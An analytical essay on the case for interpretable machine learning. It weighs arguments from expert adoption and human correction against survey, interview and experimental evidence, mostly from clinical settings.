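# Why Human Interpretability Matters for Machine Learning: Use by Domain Experts and Correction by People

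## The two arguments and the terms they need

Machine learning builds a program from examples instead of hand-written rules. For example, a lender can run a procedure on records of past loans to search for a formula that links each borrower's income, debts and payment history to whether they repaid. That formula is called a model. Some models are short enough to write on an index card. Others, such as the neural networks that classify X-rays or write text, consist of millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at the numbers how the network gets from an input to an output.

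Interpretability is the degree to which a given person can understand how a model reaches its outputs well enough for their purpose. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach point out in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning* that purposes differ: a person refused a loan may want to know what to change to get one, but that information is of little use to a data scientist looking for a bug.

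Researchers usually give two reasons for building models that people can understand, and both appear in Kim's 2015 MIT doctoral thesis, *Interactive and Interpretable Machine Learning Models for Human Machine Collaboration*. The first reason is adoption. Kim wrote that experts in fields such as medicine and emergency response will trust and work with a system only if it is transparent. The second reason is correction. People carry knowledge from one situation to another better than algorithms do, so a system for serious decisions should have some way to use what experts know. The general claim is that people who can see what a model has learned can repair faults that do not show up in its test score.

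### Training, test scores and spurious cues

Suppose the lender has 10,000 old loans. It sets 2,000 aside as a held-out test set and runs the training procedure on the other 8,000, adjusting the model until its predictions match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. Because the model was not trained on the 2,000 test loans, its error on them estimates its error on a random future case, as the University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* explain. The estimate holds only if future cases resemble the old ones.

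Overfitting means learning accidents of the training sample that do not recur in new data from the same source. If someone tries to predict coin tosses from the day's temperature, a sloping line will almost always fit the recorded tosses a little better than a flat one, although temperature has no effect on the coin. Another version of the University of Edinburgh notes explains that a linear model can never do worse than a constant guess on its own training data, even when the data are random noise. A held-out test set is used to detect this problem, since new tosses would show that the slope does not help with prediction.

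A spurious cue is an input pattern that predicts the answer throughout the collected data, including the test set, but not where people will use the model. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the problem, gives the example of a model that sorts photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. Because waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, a model can score well by responding to the background, and then fail on a landbird photographed beside a lake. Other spurious cues come from the way someone gathered the data rather than from the world, as when only the waterbird pictures in a collection happen to carry a photographer's signature. The held-out pictures share the same backgrounds and signatures, so the test score doesn't reveal that the model relies on them. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that some reliance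 on a spurious cue can even lower the error on data from the same source.

More data from the same source reduces overfitting but does not remove a spurious cue. Some evidence also suggests that overfitting is the smaller worry. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) reports critics' complaint that researchers who compete on one test set for years end up fitting their models to it. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* checked this on more than a hundred contests run by the website Kaggle. It compared the public rankings, which competitors could consult repeatedly, with final rankings based on data that the organisers used only once, and found little sign of substantial overfitting. The argument from correction therefore has to rest mainly on spurious cues and badly chosen goals.

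### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

An interpretable model is simple enough in form for a person to read directly. A short list of if-then rules is one example. Another is the generalized additive model, which has the form

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where each x is one input, such as age or blood pressure, and each f is a curve that a reader can plot and inspect by itself. A post-hoc explanation is an account of an output that a separate procedure produces afterwards, usually for a model too complex to read.

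Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished transparency, which concerns how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else one can learn from it. Lipton divided transparency into three properties. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if every input and parameter has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure; for some procedures, mathematicians can prove that training settles on a single solution. A model can have one of these properties and lack the others, and a simple form guarantees none of them. Lipton noted that a rule list thousands of lines long may be harder to grasp than a compact neural network. Even a single weight can mislead, since the weight that links vaccination to flu risk, for example, can be positive or negative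 depending on whether the model also includes old age and immune deficiency.

Post-hoc explanations may not match what the model did. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes predictive accuracy, which is how well the model fits the world, from descriptive accuracy, which is how well the explanation fits the model.

The most common post-hoc explanation is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to one output. LIME fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case and reports the simple model's weights. SHAP, also widely used, divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs using a rule from cooperative game theory. For images, the inputs are pixels, and the scores are usually shown as a heat map (or saliency map) laid over the picture. In the basic version, a program calculates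 how much the score for, say, "pneumonia" would change if each pixel changed slightly, and colours the pixels accordingly. The map applies only to that image, and Lipton warned that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. A map that looks sensible also doesn't prove much. *Interpretability in ML*, an online overview, describes a comparison in which an edge detector, which traces outlines without access to the model, produced pictures much like those of several heat-map methods.

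### The argument from adoption

Set out in steps, the first argument runs:

1. Experts such as doctors and loan officers must answer for their decisions.
2. To answer for a decision, a person needs reasons for it.
3. An opaque model supplies an output without reasons.
4. Experts will therefore reject opaque models, and anyone who wants experts to use a model must make it interpretable.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) defends the second step. It argues that clinicians need rationales in terms of clinical features to justify a diagnosis, and that a radiologist gains little from learning which pixels mattered to the model.

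The weak point is what counts as a reason. A doctor who relies on a laboratory test can usually defend the decision by citing the test's record, without knowing the chemistry. Reliance on a model with a good enough record might be defended the same way. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, accept this for aircraft collision avoidance, where the stakes are very high, because engineers have studied the problem and validated the systems so thoroughly that people trust them without explanations. Lipton similarly argued that if "trust" means confidence that a model will perform well, a demonstrably accurate model already deserves it, whether or not it is interpretable. Interpretability adds something only if trust covers more, such as knowing which cases the model gets wrong.

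A second difficulty is that the argument does not require the reasons to be true. An expert who wants a reason to record in the file may accept a plausible post-hoc account. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) cites psychological research in which merely being given an explanation for a claim made people think it more likely to be true. Explanations could therefore increase the adoption of bad models as easily as good ones.

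The argument is also a prediction about how experts will behave, and it doesn't settle whether they would be right to refuse. Lipton worried that winning doctors over with transparent models could hinder improvements in health care if those models predict less well.

### The argument from correction

The second argument starts from the test score instead of the user:

1. A test score is an incomplete statement of what people want from a model.
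2. People know relevant things that the data do not contain.
3. A person who can read the model can notice where it conflicts with that knowledge.
4. Such a person can therefore improve the model in ways that the score alone would never prompt.

Doshi-Velez and Kim gave the best-known version of the first step, arguing that the need for interpretability comes from incompleteness in how someone has specified the problem. They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify and reason about the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position, but nobody can do that with a goal that is missing from the specification. Their examples include a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control but ignores whether patients will keep taking the treatment, and a lender who wants fair decisions but cannot write down everything fairness involves. Lipton reached much the same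 view, tracing the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between a model's test-set performance and the real consequences of using it. One of his examples was a model that rated pneumonia patients as being at lower risk of death if they had asthma.

An incomplete score does not by itself show that reading the model will fix the problem. Lipton suggested that better objectives and metrics would close some of the gap, and clever testing can close more. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give an example that counts against their own case for interpretability. In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences and must decide whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. Models trained on popular datasets could answer many questions correctly after seeing only one of the two sentences. Researchers discovered this by varying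 the inputs, without needing to look inside the models. Lee and colleagues hope that interpretation will make such discoveries less dependent on luck.

The third step, that people can read the model and notice the conflict, is the most doubtful. Lee and colleagues describe a toy translation model whose training data contain only male doctors. One of its neurons activates whenever the model picks a masculine word. The neuron could stand for "doctor", which would suggest bias, or for "male", which would not. Both readings fit the training data perfectly, and only new cases can separate them. Experts are also short of time and open to persuasion. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, regard domain experts as a uniquely valuable check on a model but warn that interpretation methods can offer them plausible rationalisations. They recommend blind review with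 decoys. In one heart-disease project they describe, biologists judged the gene interactions a model had picked out, mixed with decoys taken from the middle of the model's ranking or chosen at random, without knowing which were which.

The expert may also be wrong when the model is right, and a correction then makes the model worse. The argument tends to leave out this possibility.

### From correction to interactive learning

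Interactive learning is training in which a person repeatedly inspects a model, corrects it and sees the updated model. The case for it extends the argument from correction. One round of reading and repair may help but leave other faults or introduce new ones, which a further round can catch. This extension also assumes that people can state corrections in a form the training procedure can use, that the model stays readable after each update, and that the gains justify the experts' hours.

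The argument for interactive learning also has to show why it is better than simpler ways of using human knowledge. Kim discusses two of these. In active learning, the algorithm picks the examples it would learn most from, and a person labels them without needing to understand the model. In a search-and-rescue system, rescuers' knowledge of how lost people move was used once, as a starting assumption, and the rescuers could not see its effect or revise it afterward.

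Kim's system, the interactive Bayesian Case Model, sorts items into groups and represents each group by a real example, its prototype, and the features that matter most for membership. A user can promote another item to prototype or mark different features as important. The system then regroups everything, balancing the request against the patterns in the data, and shows the user when the two conflict. Kim tested it on sets of coloured shapes that could be grouped in several ways, all equally good by the model's internal measure. Sixteen participants, four in each of four conditions, got groupings closer to what they intended with the interactive version than without it. Twelve teachers of introductory Python then used it to group students' code before grading. They reported more satisfaction, and a better view of the range of answers, than with a version that only offered new groupings on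 request.

These results support the argument in its easiest case. When several groupings score equally well, only the user's intention can decide between them, so the user cannot be mistaken. Predicting who will survive pneumonia is different because the patients' outcomes determine who was right.

### How the two arguments come apart

Either argument could hold without the other. Loan officers might refuse every opaque model and still overlook faults in the readable ones they accept. Engineers and a few specialists might read a model, repair it before release and hand it to doctors who never ask how it works. Weld and Bansal list user acceptance separately from the detection of wrong objectives and inadequate features, which fits this distinction. Adoption also requires an explanation that satisfies the user, while correction requires one that is accurate about the model. An explanation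 that reassures people may make them less inclined to look for faults.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Surveys and interviews record what experts say they need, but they are weak evidence of what experts do with a working tool under time pressure. Records of use show what people adopted but seldom why, since a readable model may also have been cheap, available early or legally convenient. Counts of users can also mislead. Sanchez and Yu report that NHS England is providing AI tools to more than half a million clinicians, but we can infer little from that number about how many let the tools influence a diagnosis.

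Researchers can isolate the effect of an explanation by showing it to some participants and withholding it from others. How widely the result applies depends on who took part and what they did. Doshi-Velez and Kim rank evaluations on this basis. Tests with experts doing their real task give the strongest evidence but are the most expensive. Tests with laypeople doing simplified tasks come next. Measurements without people, such as counting a model's rules, come last and are meaningful only if earlier human studies have validated the measure. Orgad and colleagues call for tests on people because earlier work suggests that explanations do not reliably improve performance.

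A case report can prove that someone found a serious fault by reading a model that had scored well. It cannot show how often this happens, because few people write up cases where they read a model and found nothing. Theory can show that, under stated assumptions, a test score must miss a certain kind of fault, but experiments are needed to find out whether a person would notice it.

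## Surveys and interviews: what experts say they need from a model

The claim that doctors demand explanations from computers goes back at least to Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*. They asked 146 physicians what they wanted from consultation systems, programs that advise on diagnosis and treatment. Of the 146, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing and filled in the questionnaire before it began. The other 61 were among 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated local physicians who received the questionnaire but had not signed up for the course. Of the whole sample, 46% had no experience with computers.

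The physicians rated 15 statements about what such systems should do. Ratings could run from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

| A consultation system should… | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| Be portable and flexible, for use at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Improve the cost efficiency of tests and therapies | 0.85 |
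| Learn automatically from medical experts | 0.84 |
| Display common sense | 0.75 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Not reduce the need for specialists | 0.46 |
| Demand little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| Respond to voice commands, without typing | 0.26 |
| Not reduce the need for paraprofessionals | 0.26 |
| Greatly reduce the technical knowledge physicians must learn | −0.08 |
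| Never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

Physicians rated explanation first and accuracy near the bottom. These ratings don't fully support Teach and Shortliffe's conclusion that physicians would reject a system that gave its advice dogmatically, even if the advice was very accurate. Both statements about accuracy described perfection, and a physician who doesn't expect perfection may still care a great deal whether a system is right 70% or 95% of the time. The physicians also didn't have to choose between a more accurate system and one that explained itself. Teach and Shortliffe advised developers that physicians would accept a system that performs as well as a human expert, provided it could also explain itself and interact well, so they were already assuming a high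 level of accuracy.

The ranking stayed the same when half of the course participants filled in the questionnaire again after the course, although their average rating across all 15 demands rose from 0.44 to 0.72. However, their teachers were researchers who built consultation systems. Teach and Shortliffe also cautioned that they could not generalise to American physicians with certainty because almost all their respondents had academic ties, but they saw no reason to expect a very different result nationwide.

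### The American Medical Association surveys

The American Medical Association's *Physician sentiments around the use of AI in health care* (2025) reports a much larger survey, from November 2024, in which 1,183 practising physicians rated how important each of 21 attributes was for bringing AI tools into their practice. Explanation ranked near the bottom. The table gives the share who rated each attribute 4 or 5 on a five-point scale.

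| Attribute | Rated important |
|---|---|
| A designated channel for feedback when issues arise | 88% |
| Assurance of data privacy from the practice and the records vendor | 85% |
| Good integration with the electronic health record | 84% |
| Good integration with practice workflows | 84% |
| Proper training on the tool | 84% |
| Coverage under standard malpractice insurance | 83% |
| Validation of safety and efficacy by a trusted entity, with monitoring | 82% |
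| No liability for the model's errors | 82% |
| Proof that the tool is as good as traditional care, or better | 81% |
| Physician oversight of the implementation | 79% |
| Implementation in a reasonable time | 78% |
| Evidence of safety and efficacy in peer-reviewed publications | 77% |
| Intuitive use without special training | 76% |
| Fit with the practice's strategy | 75% |
| Patients' informed consent and no misuse of their data | 74% |
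| Return on investment in a reasonable time | 68% |
| A feeling that someone has addressed bias in the model | 67% |
| Understanding the model's inputs and outputs ("white box" or explainable AI) | 58% |
| Status as the standard of care | 56% |
| Recommendation by leaders in the practice or specialty | 50% |
| Use by other physicians they know | 46% |

Explainability ranked 18th of 21 items, and the share of physicians who valued it fell from 62% to 58% in a year. That is still a majority, but physicians cared more about nearly everything else, including proof that the tool works. Several of the highest-rated items concern who is told, who pays, and who is liable when the tool is wrong. These responses fit the premise of the argument from adoption, that experts must answer for their decisions. They give less support to the next step, that experts therefore need reasons for a model's outputs,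 because many physicians seem to look for protection in insurance and outside validation at least as much as in reasons they could give for a particular output.

The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) reports similar results from the 2026 survey. In it, 88% of physicians called robust validation of safety and efficacy critical for broader adoption, and 86% said the same of data privacy. The announcement gives no figure for explainability. Physicians also ranked clear liability frameworks first among the regulatory actions that would build their trust. In 2024 the top choice was more oversight of AI medical devices, which 47% ranked first. Liability was not an option that year, so the change may reflect the new option rather than a shift in physicians' views.

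### How the wording changes the ranking

Physicians in the 2024 survey ranked explanation well below evidence of performance in one question and slightly above it in another. In the latter, the American Medical Association asked what information would help them understand an AI tool's capabilities, and 77% gave a high usefulness rating to clear information and references explaining how the AI reached its decisions. That tied for fourth place out of 15, ahead of performance metrics and validation at 73%.

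Neither figure is the true level of demand for explanation. The two questions differ in substance, because something can be useful without being important for adoption. "White box" is also engineers' jargon that some physicians may not have understood, while "information and references" suggests something a doctor could look up, perhaps including the medical literature.

The difference in how accuracy was worded matters just as much. In 1981, physicians gave "never make an incorrect diagnosis" a negative rating. In 2024, 81% of respondents said it was important to have proof that a system is as good as traditional care. Doctors' views may have changed over four decades, but the second statement is also a far more reasonable demand, and I expect it would have rated higher in 1981 too.

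For *Towards HCXAI*, a smaller study, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six healthcare professionals and collected 41 questionnaires. Clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability as factors in trust, yet the professionals consistently demanded explanations. These findings are compatible if validation persuades people to adopt a tool in the clinic and explanations help them with individual patients.

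Interviewers can also suggest the answer in the question. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a study of a scheduling prototype, the moderator asked one participant, "Did the explanations help to improve trust in the AI as well?" The participant said yes, and the paper presents this as direct confirmation that explanations build trust. Asking what, if anything, had changed the participant's trust would have given better evidence.

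### Inferring needs from judgements of cases

Researchers can learn what matters to people without asking them directly, by having them rate cases with varied details and calculating which details change the ratings. Ríos-Díaz (2026) did this in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI* with 275 Spanish healthcare professionals, who each evaluated 16 scenarios involving clinical AI. The scenarios varied in three "outcome" signals (accuracy, timing of the intervention and prognosis) and five "process" signals (familiarity of the interface, explainability, team consensus, supervision and personalisation).

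Explainability had an estimated effect on trust of 0.63, compared with only 0.10 for stated accuracy. But it did no more for trust than a familiar interface (0.71) or team consensus (0.64), neither of which requires anyone to understand the model. This weakens the support that the comparison with accuracy gives to the argument from adoption.

The small effect of accuracy needs careful interpretation because it depends on which accuracy levels the scenarios compare. A difference between 90% and 92% would naturally move people less than a difference between 60% and 95%. Clinicians may also discount an accuracy figure if they aren't told who measured it. Ríos-Díaz attributes 80.3% of the total effect to process signals, but five of the eight signals were process signals, so they would have accounted for 62.5% if all eight had mattered equally.

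The result for team consensus contrasts with the American survey, where use by other physicians came last, at 46%. The two studies differ in country, profession and wording, and a team's agreement is not the same as a colleague's use of a tool. Still, clinicians may follow their colleagues more than they realise, or more than they say, since few doctors would want to tell a surveyor that they would adopt a tool because everyone else had.

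### What experts mean by an explanation

Interviews involve too few people to measure how common a need is, but they can show what people mean when they ask for an explanation. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten clinicians from intensive care and emergency medicine at a children's hospital in Toronto. Each clinician imagined a tool that contradicted their own impression of a patient. In the intensive care scenario, the tool warned of imminent cardiac arrest in a patient the clinician had not been worried about, and in the emergency scenario, it gave a high-risk score to a patient who looked well.

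The clinicians saw explanations mainly as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which patient characteristics had driven a prediction, so that they could compare it with their own judgement. They also wanted to know how certain the model was and what it had missed, such as part of the patient's history. Intensive care clinicians were interested in the changes over time that had led to an alarm. Examples of similar past patients, which some researchers offer as explanations, appealed to them for diagnosis but not in an emergency, when there is no time to study them. One senior clinician wanted to see the equation and its weights, unless that was too much detail to be useful.

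A model that nobody can read could meet most of these needs. A neural network can come with a certainty score, a list of known limitations and a feature attribution, although the attribution may be wrong about what the network did. The clinicians would even accept a less accurate model if they understood why it fell short. Tonekaboni and colleagues report that familiar performance measures mattered when clinicians first took up a tool, but continued use depended on its being repeatedly right about their own patients.

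Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 17 nurses, physicians and other prescribers at two American hospitals that had installed a system called CONCERN. It shows a green, yellow or red circle for a patient's risk of deterioration, and clicking the circle shows the factors behind the prediction. The clinicians said that the system's accuracy and their understanding of it both affected their trust. They judged accuracy partly by whether the colour matched their own impression of the patient. One nurse said that a green circle for a worrying patient could damage trust, but others treated the system as one source of information among several and did not mind a mismatch.

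Agreement with an experienced nurse is some evidence that a prediction is right. But a warning is most valuable when the clinician has not already seen the problem, and judging the tool by agreement counts those warnings against it. CONCERN also bases its predictions on nurses' notes and how often they record vital signs, because nurses document differently when they are worried. A prediction that matches a nurse's judgment may therefore partly reflect her own concern.

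Developers can misjudge these needs. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The AI experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance metrics, while the clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output within their existing routines. The clinicians largely left trust and accountability to institutions, but reported limited legal and organisational support when the system was uncertain or wrong. The American physicians had similar concerns about liability and feedback.

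Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies, in fields including banking and healthcare. Most were data scientists or machine learning engineers, so the interviews are better evidence of how companies handle interpretability than of what domain experts need. The practitioners described interpretability as something people in different roles negotiate while planning, building and deploying a model. They also said explanations helped data scientists and their colleagues trust each other as well as the model. If so, a doctor or loan officer may reasonably accept a model because a trusted colleague has examined it, without examining it personally.

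### Features that users can understand

Even a model with a simple form can be hard for its users to understand. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 child welfare screeners and supervisors in a Colorado county. Screeners decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate, usually in a team that spends five to ten minutes on each case weighing "risk factors" against "protective factors". The county was introducing a linear regression, which adds up weighted inputs, to predict whether a child would be removed from home within two years. The model used 461 inputs, or features, to give each case a score from 1 to 20.

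The researchers first watched three teams work through past cases with only the score to help them. The teams often ignored it when it conflicted with their intuition, and one said afterwards that they "wish we knew how we got to the score." The researchers then built a set of displays and tried them with 13 screeners. *Systems for Usable Machine Learning* (Zytek, 2025) reports that the screeners found a list of each factor's contribution to the score helpful in 91.8% of their case analyses, and a sandbox for changing the inputs helpful in only 16.4%. They wanted explanations of individual cases and never chose a display of which factors mattered most to the model overall.

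The factors themselves were hard to interpret. The model contained the child's age both as a number and as a set of yes-or-no age bands, so the display could show one version of age mattering a lot and another not at all. Screeners also struggled to interpret statements about a child that were marked "false". One saw that missing birth dates for two parents had lowered the risk score, and could not understand why missing dates would mean less risk. This may have been a fault in the model or a real pattern in how the county keeps its records, but the screener could not tell which from the display.

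Zytek and her colleagues combined the age bands into one factor, reworded false statements as true ones ("child does not have siblings"), and showed ten factors by default. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) concluded more generally that models are only as interpretable as their features. Developers often convert data to suit the training procedure, and the paper argues that they need to put just as much work into converting it back for the user.

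Zytek went further and suggested that explanations accurate about the world may be more useful to such users than explanations faithful to the model. That may be right for getting people to adopt a model, but they need faithful explanations to correct it. Adding up the contributions of several age bands is harmless because the total stays the same, but replacing a strange factor with a more plausible one would hide the factor from a reviewer who needs to see it to correct the model.

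### Why stated needs may not predict behaviour

Survey respondents can call something important without giving anything up for it. In the American Medical Association survey, 58% of physicians rated explainability important and 66% already used AI for at least one of the listed tasks, so at least 24% did both. Some of them may have had explainable tools, and many used AI for paperwork, where the stakes are lower. Even so, "important" can mean anything from a condition a physician would insist on to a feature that would be nice to have, and the argument from adoption holds only if physicians mean the former.

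People also answer before they know what using the tool is like. Nearly half of the 1981 sample had never used a computer, and the Toronto clinicians were responding to imaginary alarms. After months of interviews, Zytek found certain problems, including the confusion over features, only when screeners worked through simulated cases. Users' needs can also shrink with practice. One participant in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* felt more confident by the third attempt, and another said the AI's advice had been confusing at first but became clear with use.

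Recruitment adds a further bias. The Toronto clinicians already knew about machine learning tools, and Hong and colleagues looked for people who had dealt with interpretability problems or had to communicate a model's results. Such people probably think about explanation more than their colleagues do. Interviews could also understate the need, because a physician who has never seen an opaque model fail may rate explanation as unimportant until she sees one fail. Tonekaboni and colleagues left open whether clinicians find tools that meet their stated requirements more useful or keep using them longer.

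## Controlled experiments: what explanations do to trust and decisions

Experiments can test whether explanations do what experts hope, but only if some participants get the model's advice without an explanation. If people who get advice with explanations do better than people with no model, the advice alone may account for the improvement.

### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Researchers measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Reported trust is how much people say they trust the model when they fill in a questionnaire. Researchers often also ask how confident people are in their own decisions. Reliance is how closely people's decisions follow the model's advice. Accuracy is how often their final decisions are right.

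Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. The invented figures below show how two groups might use its advice.

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating, out of 5 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Right advice followed, out of 70 | 56 | 63 |
| Wrong advice followed, out of 30 | 9 | 16 |
| All advice followed, out of 100 | 65 | 79 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 77 | 77 |

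The second group trusts the model more and follows it 14 more times. The advice is right in seven of those cases and wrong in the other seven, so accuracy stays the same.

More generally, let p be the share of cases in which the advice is right. If an explanation raises the rate at which people follow right advice by a, and the rate at which they follow wrong advice by b, accuracy on yes-or-no questions changes by

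p × a − (1 − p) × b

If a model is right 90% of the time on questions with two possible answers, an explanation that makes people 10 percentage points more likely to follow its advice, good or bad, raises their accuracy by 8 points. Their accuracy improves even though they are no better at judging the advice. To find out whether an explanation helps people catch errors, researchers have to look separately at the cases where the model was wrong. On questions with more than two possible answers, people who reject a wrong answer still have to find the right one.

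### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each assessed 20 cases. For each case, they read a short description of the patient, viewed at least one scan, and typed in a diagnosis. One group worked without AI. The other three received advice from OpenAI's language model GPT-4, each in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

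| Format of the advice | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Ranked list of five | 30 | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Step-by-step reasoning also beat the unexplained diagnosis by 7.2 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 14.2. This is the relevant comparison for explanation, but it is confounded because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its answers as well as its explanations. It got 16 of the 20 cases right with step-by-step reasoning and 15 when it gave a diagnosis alone. One more right answer could add up to five points to the score of a radiologist who would otherwise have missed the case, which would account for most of the 7.2-point difference.

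Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove the confound in two ways. They first ran a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage. They then kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, and the advantage was no longer significant. The second test used fewer cases, which makes a real effect harder to detect, and they object that it discards the cases where AI support made the most difference. But the formats differed in correctness in those cases, so they are poor evidence of what reasoning adds to the same advice.

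The figures from Spitzer and colleagues give little support to their view that the reasoning worked by helping radiologists spot GPT-4's mistakes. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning agreed with wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time. Those who saw a single diagnosis with little explanation did so 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether that explanation was correct. The reasoning looks protective only when compared with the ranked list, where radiologists agreed with a wrong first diagnosis in 63.3% to 80.0% of cases.

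The formats differed more when GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis but explained it wrongly. Radiologists agreed with it 94.0% of the time after seeing step-by-step reasoning and 81.2% of the time after seeing only a diagnosis. Radiologists who were checking the reasoning would probably have hesitated when they found a mistake, although some may have reached the same diagnosis independently. GPT-4 alone also scored higher than any of the groups, so a format that simply made radiologists defer to it more often would have improved their results.

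The radiologists rated the three kinds of help as about equally useful, so a hospital that chose among them by asking its staff would have had no reason to prefer the one with the best results.

### Confidence can rise without accuracy

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated advice from explanation by revealing them one at a time. They gave 27 people visual puzzles, each a pattern with one panel missing. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw either a heat map or a written explanation. They could change their answer at each stage.

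*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used the same three steps with eight clinicians, who chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients. Error was the difference between the dose a clinician chose and the dose an expert panel recommended.

| | Alone | With advice | With advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
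| Puzzles: correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Puzzles: confidence, out of 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |
| Insulin: average error, in units | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Insulin: confidence, out of 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

In the puzzle study, the AI's advice improved accuracy, but the explanation only raised confidence. Cohen and colleagues told participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and most participants would have done better by copying its answers. No group took a third look at the puzzle without an explanation, so some of the added confidence may have come from having more time to think.

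The insulin results are more favourable to explanation. Clinicians were significantly more accurate when they saw a suggested dose with an explanation than when they worked alone, but the improvement over seeing the dose without an explanation was too small to distinguish from chance. Familiarity may also have helped, because they saw the same patients each time, at least a week apart, and the explanation came last.

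Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested a system called AICare with 16 clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics. AICare plots a patient's risk over time, lists the factors behind it, and adds a written summary. Each clinician judged five cases with AICare and five from ordinary records. With AICare, average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5, and clinicians reported less mental effort. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, but the difference was not significant. The researchers could measure accuracy for only eight of the clinicians, and a single case moved a clinician's score by 20 points. They did not test AICare's predictions without the explanations, so it is unclear whether the predictions or the explanations made clinicians more confident.

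Some of the better evidence that explanations can improve accuracy comes from studies of dermatologists. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that names the features dermatologists use to tell melanomas from moles. Dermatologists trusted it more than an AI without explanations and were more confident in their diagnoses. In a follow-up with 76 dermatologists, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that accuracy also rose, from 79.9% with AI that gave no explanations to 82.7% with AI that did. Each dermatologist saw 16 images, so the average gain was less than half an image. Of the 76, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The dermatologists always saw the images without explanations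 first and then the same images with explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing them again.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

All these accuracy figures depend on someone knowing the right answer. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, studied a task where experts often disagree. Eight professional sleep scorers marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings. Their unaided marks agreed only slightly more than they would by chance.

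Kraft and colleagues therefore compared the scorers' marks with two standards, using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false arousals. The first standard was a consensus of the scorers' unaided marks and those of the hospital's original annotator. By that standard, the average score was 0.57 both with and without AI help. With help, scorers found more of the arousals but also accepted many false ones. The second standard was the hospital's own labels, which came from the same source as the model's training data. Against these labels, AI help raised the average from 0.42 to 0.56. The model had moved the scorers closer to the hospital's way of scoring, which is useful if the hospital scores well and harmful if it doesn't.

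Kraft and colleagues also report that explained advice beat unexplained advice by about 18% overall, and by about 30% when scorers used it to review work they had already finished. These percentages compare each team's score with the model's own score on the same recording. In the underlying scores, however, teams did better with explanations in the review task (0.59 against 0.52) but worse when they had the AI from the start (0.54 against 0.58).

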